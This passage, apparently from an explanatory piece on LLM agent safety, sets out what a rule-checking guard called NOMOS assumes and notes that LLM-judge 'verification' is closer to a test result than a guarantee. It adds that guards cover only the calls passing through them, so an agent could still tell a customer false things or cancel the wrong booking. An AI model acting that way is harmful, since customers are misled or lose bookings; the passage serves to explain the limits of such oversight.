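| *NOMOS* | Rules that passed a check before deployment, applied to each call | That the rules match the document, and that users tell the truth |

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) uses "verification" both for proofs and for methods in which one language model judges another's plan. The judging model can make mistakes, so its approval is closer to a test result than to a guarantee.

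Even a perfect guard covers only the calls that pass through it, so an agent can still give a customer false information in its reply. It can also cancel the wrong one of two refundable bookings, because no rule forbids that call.
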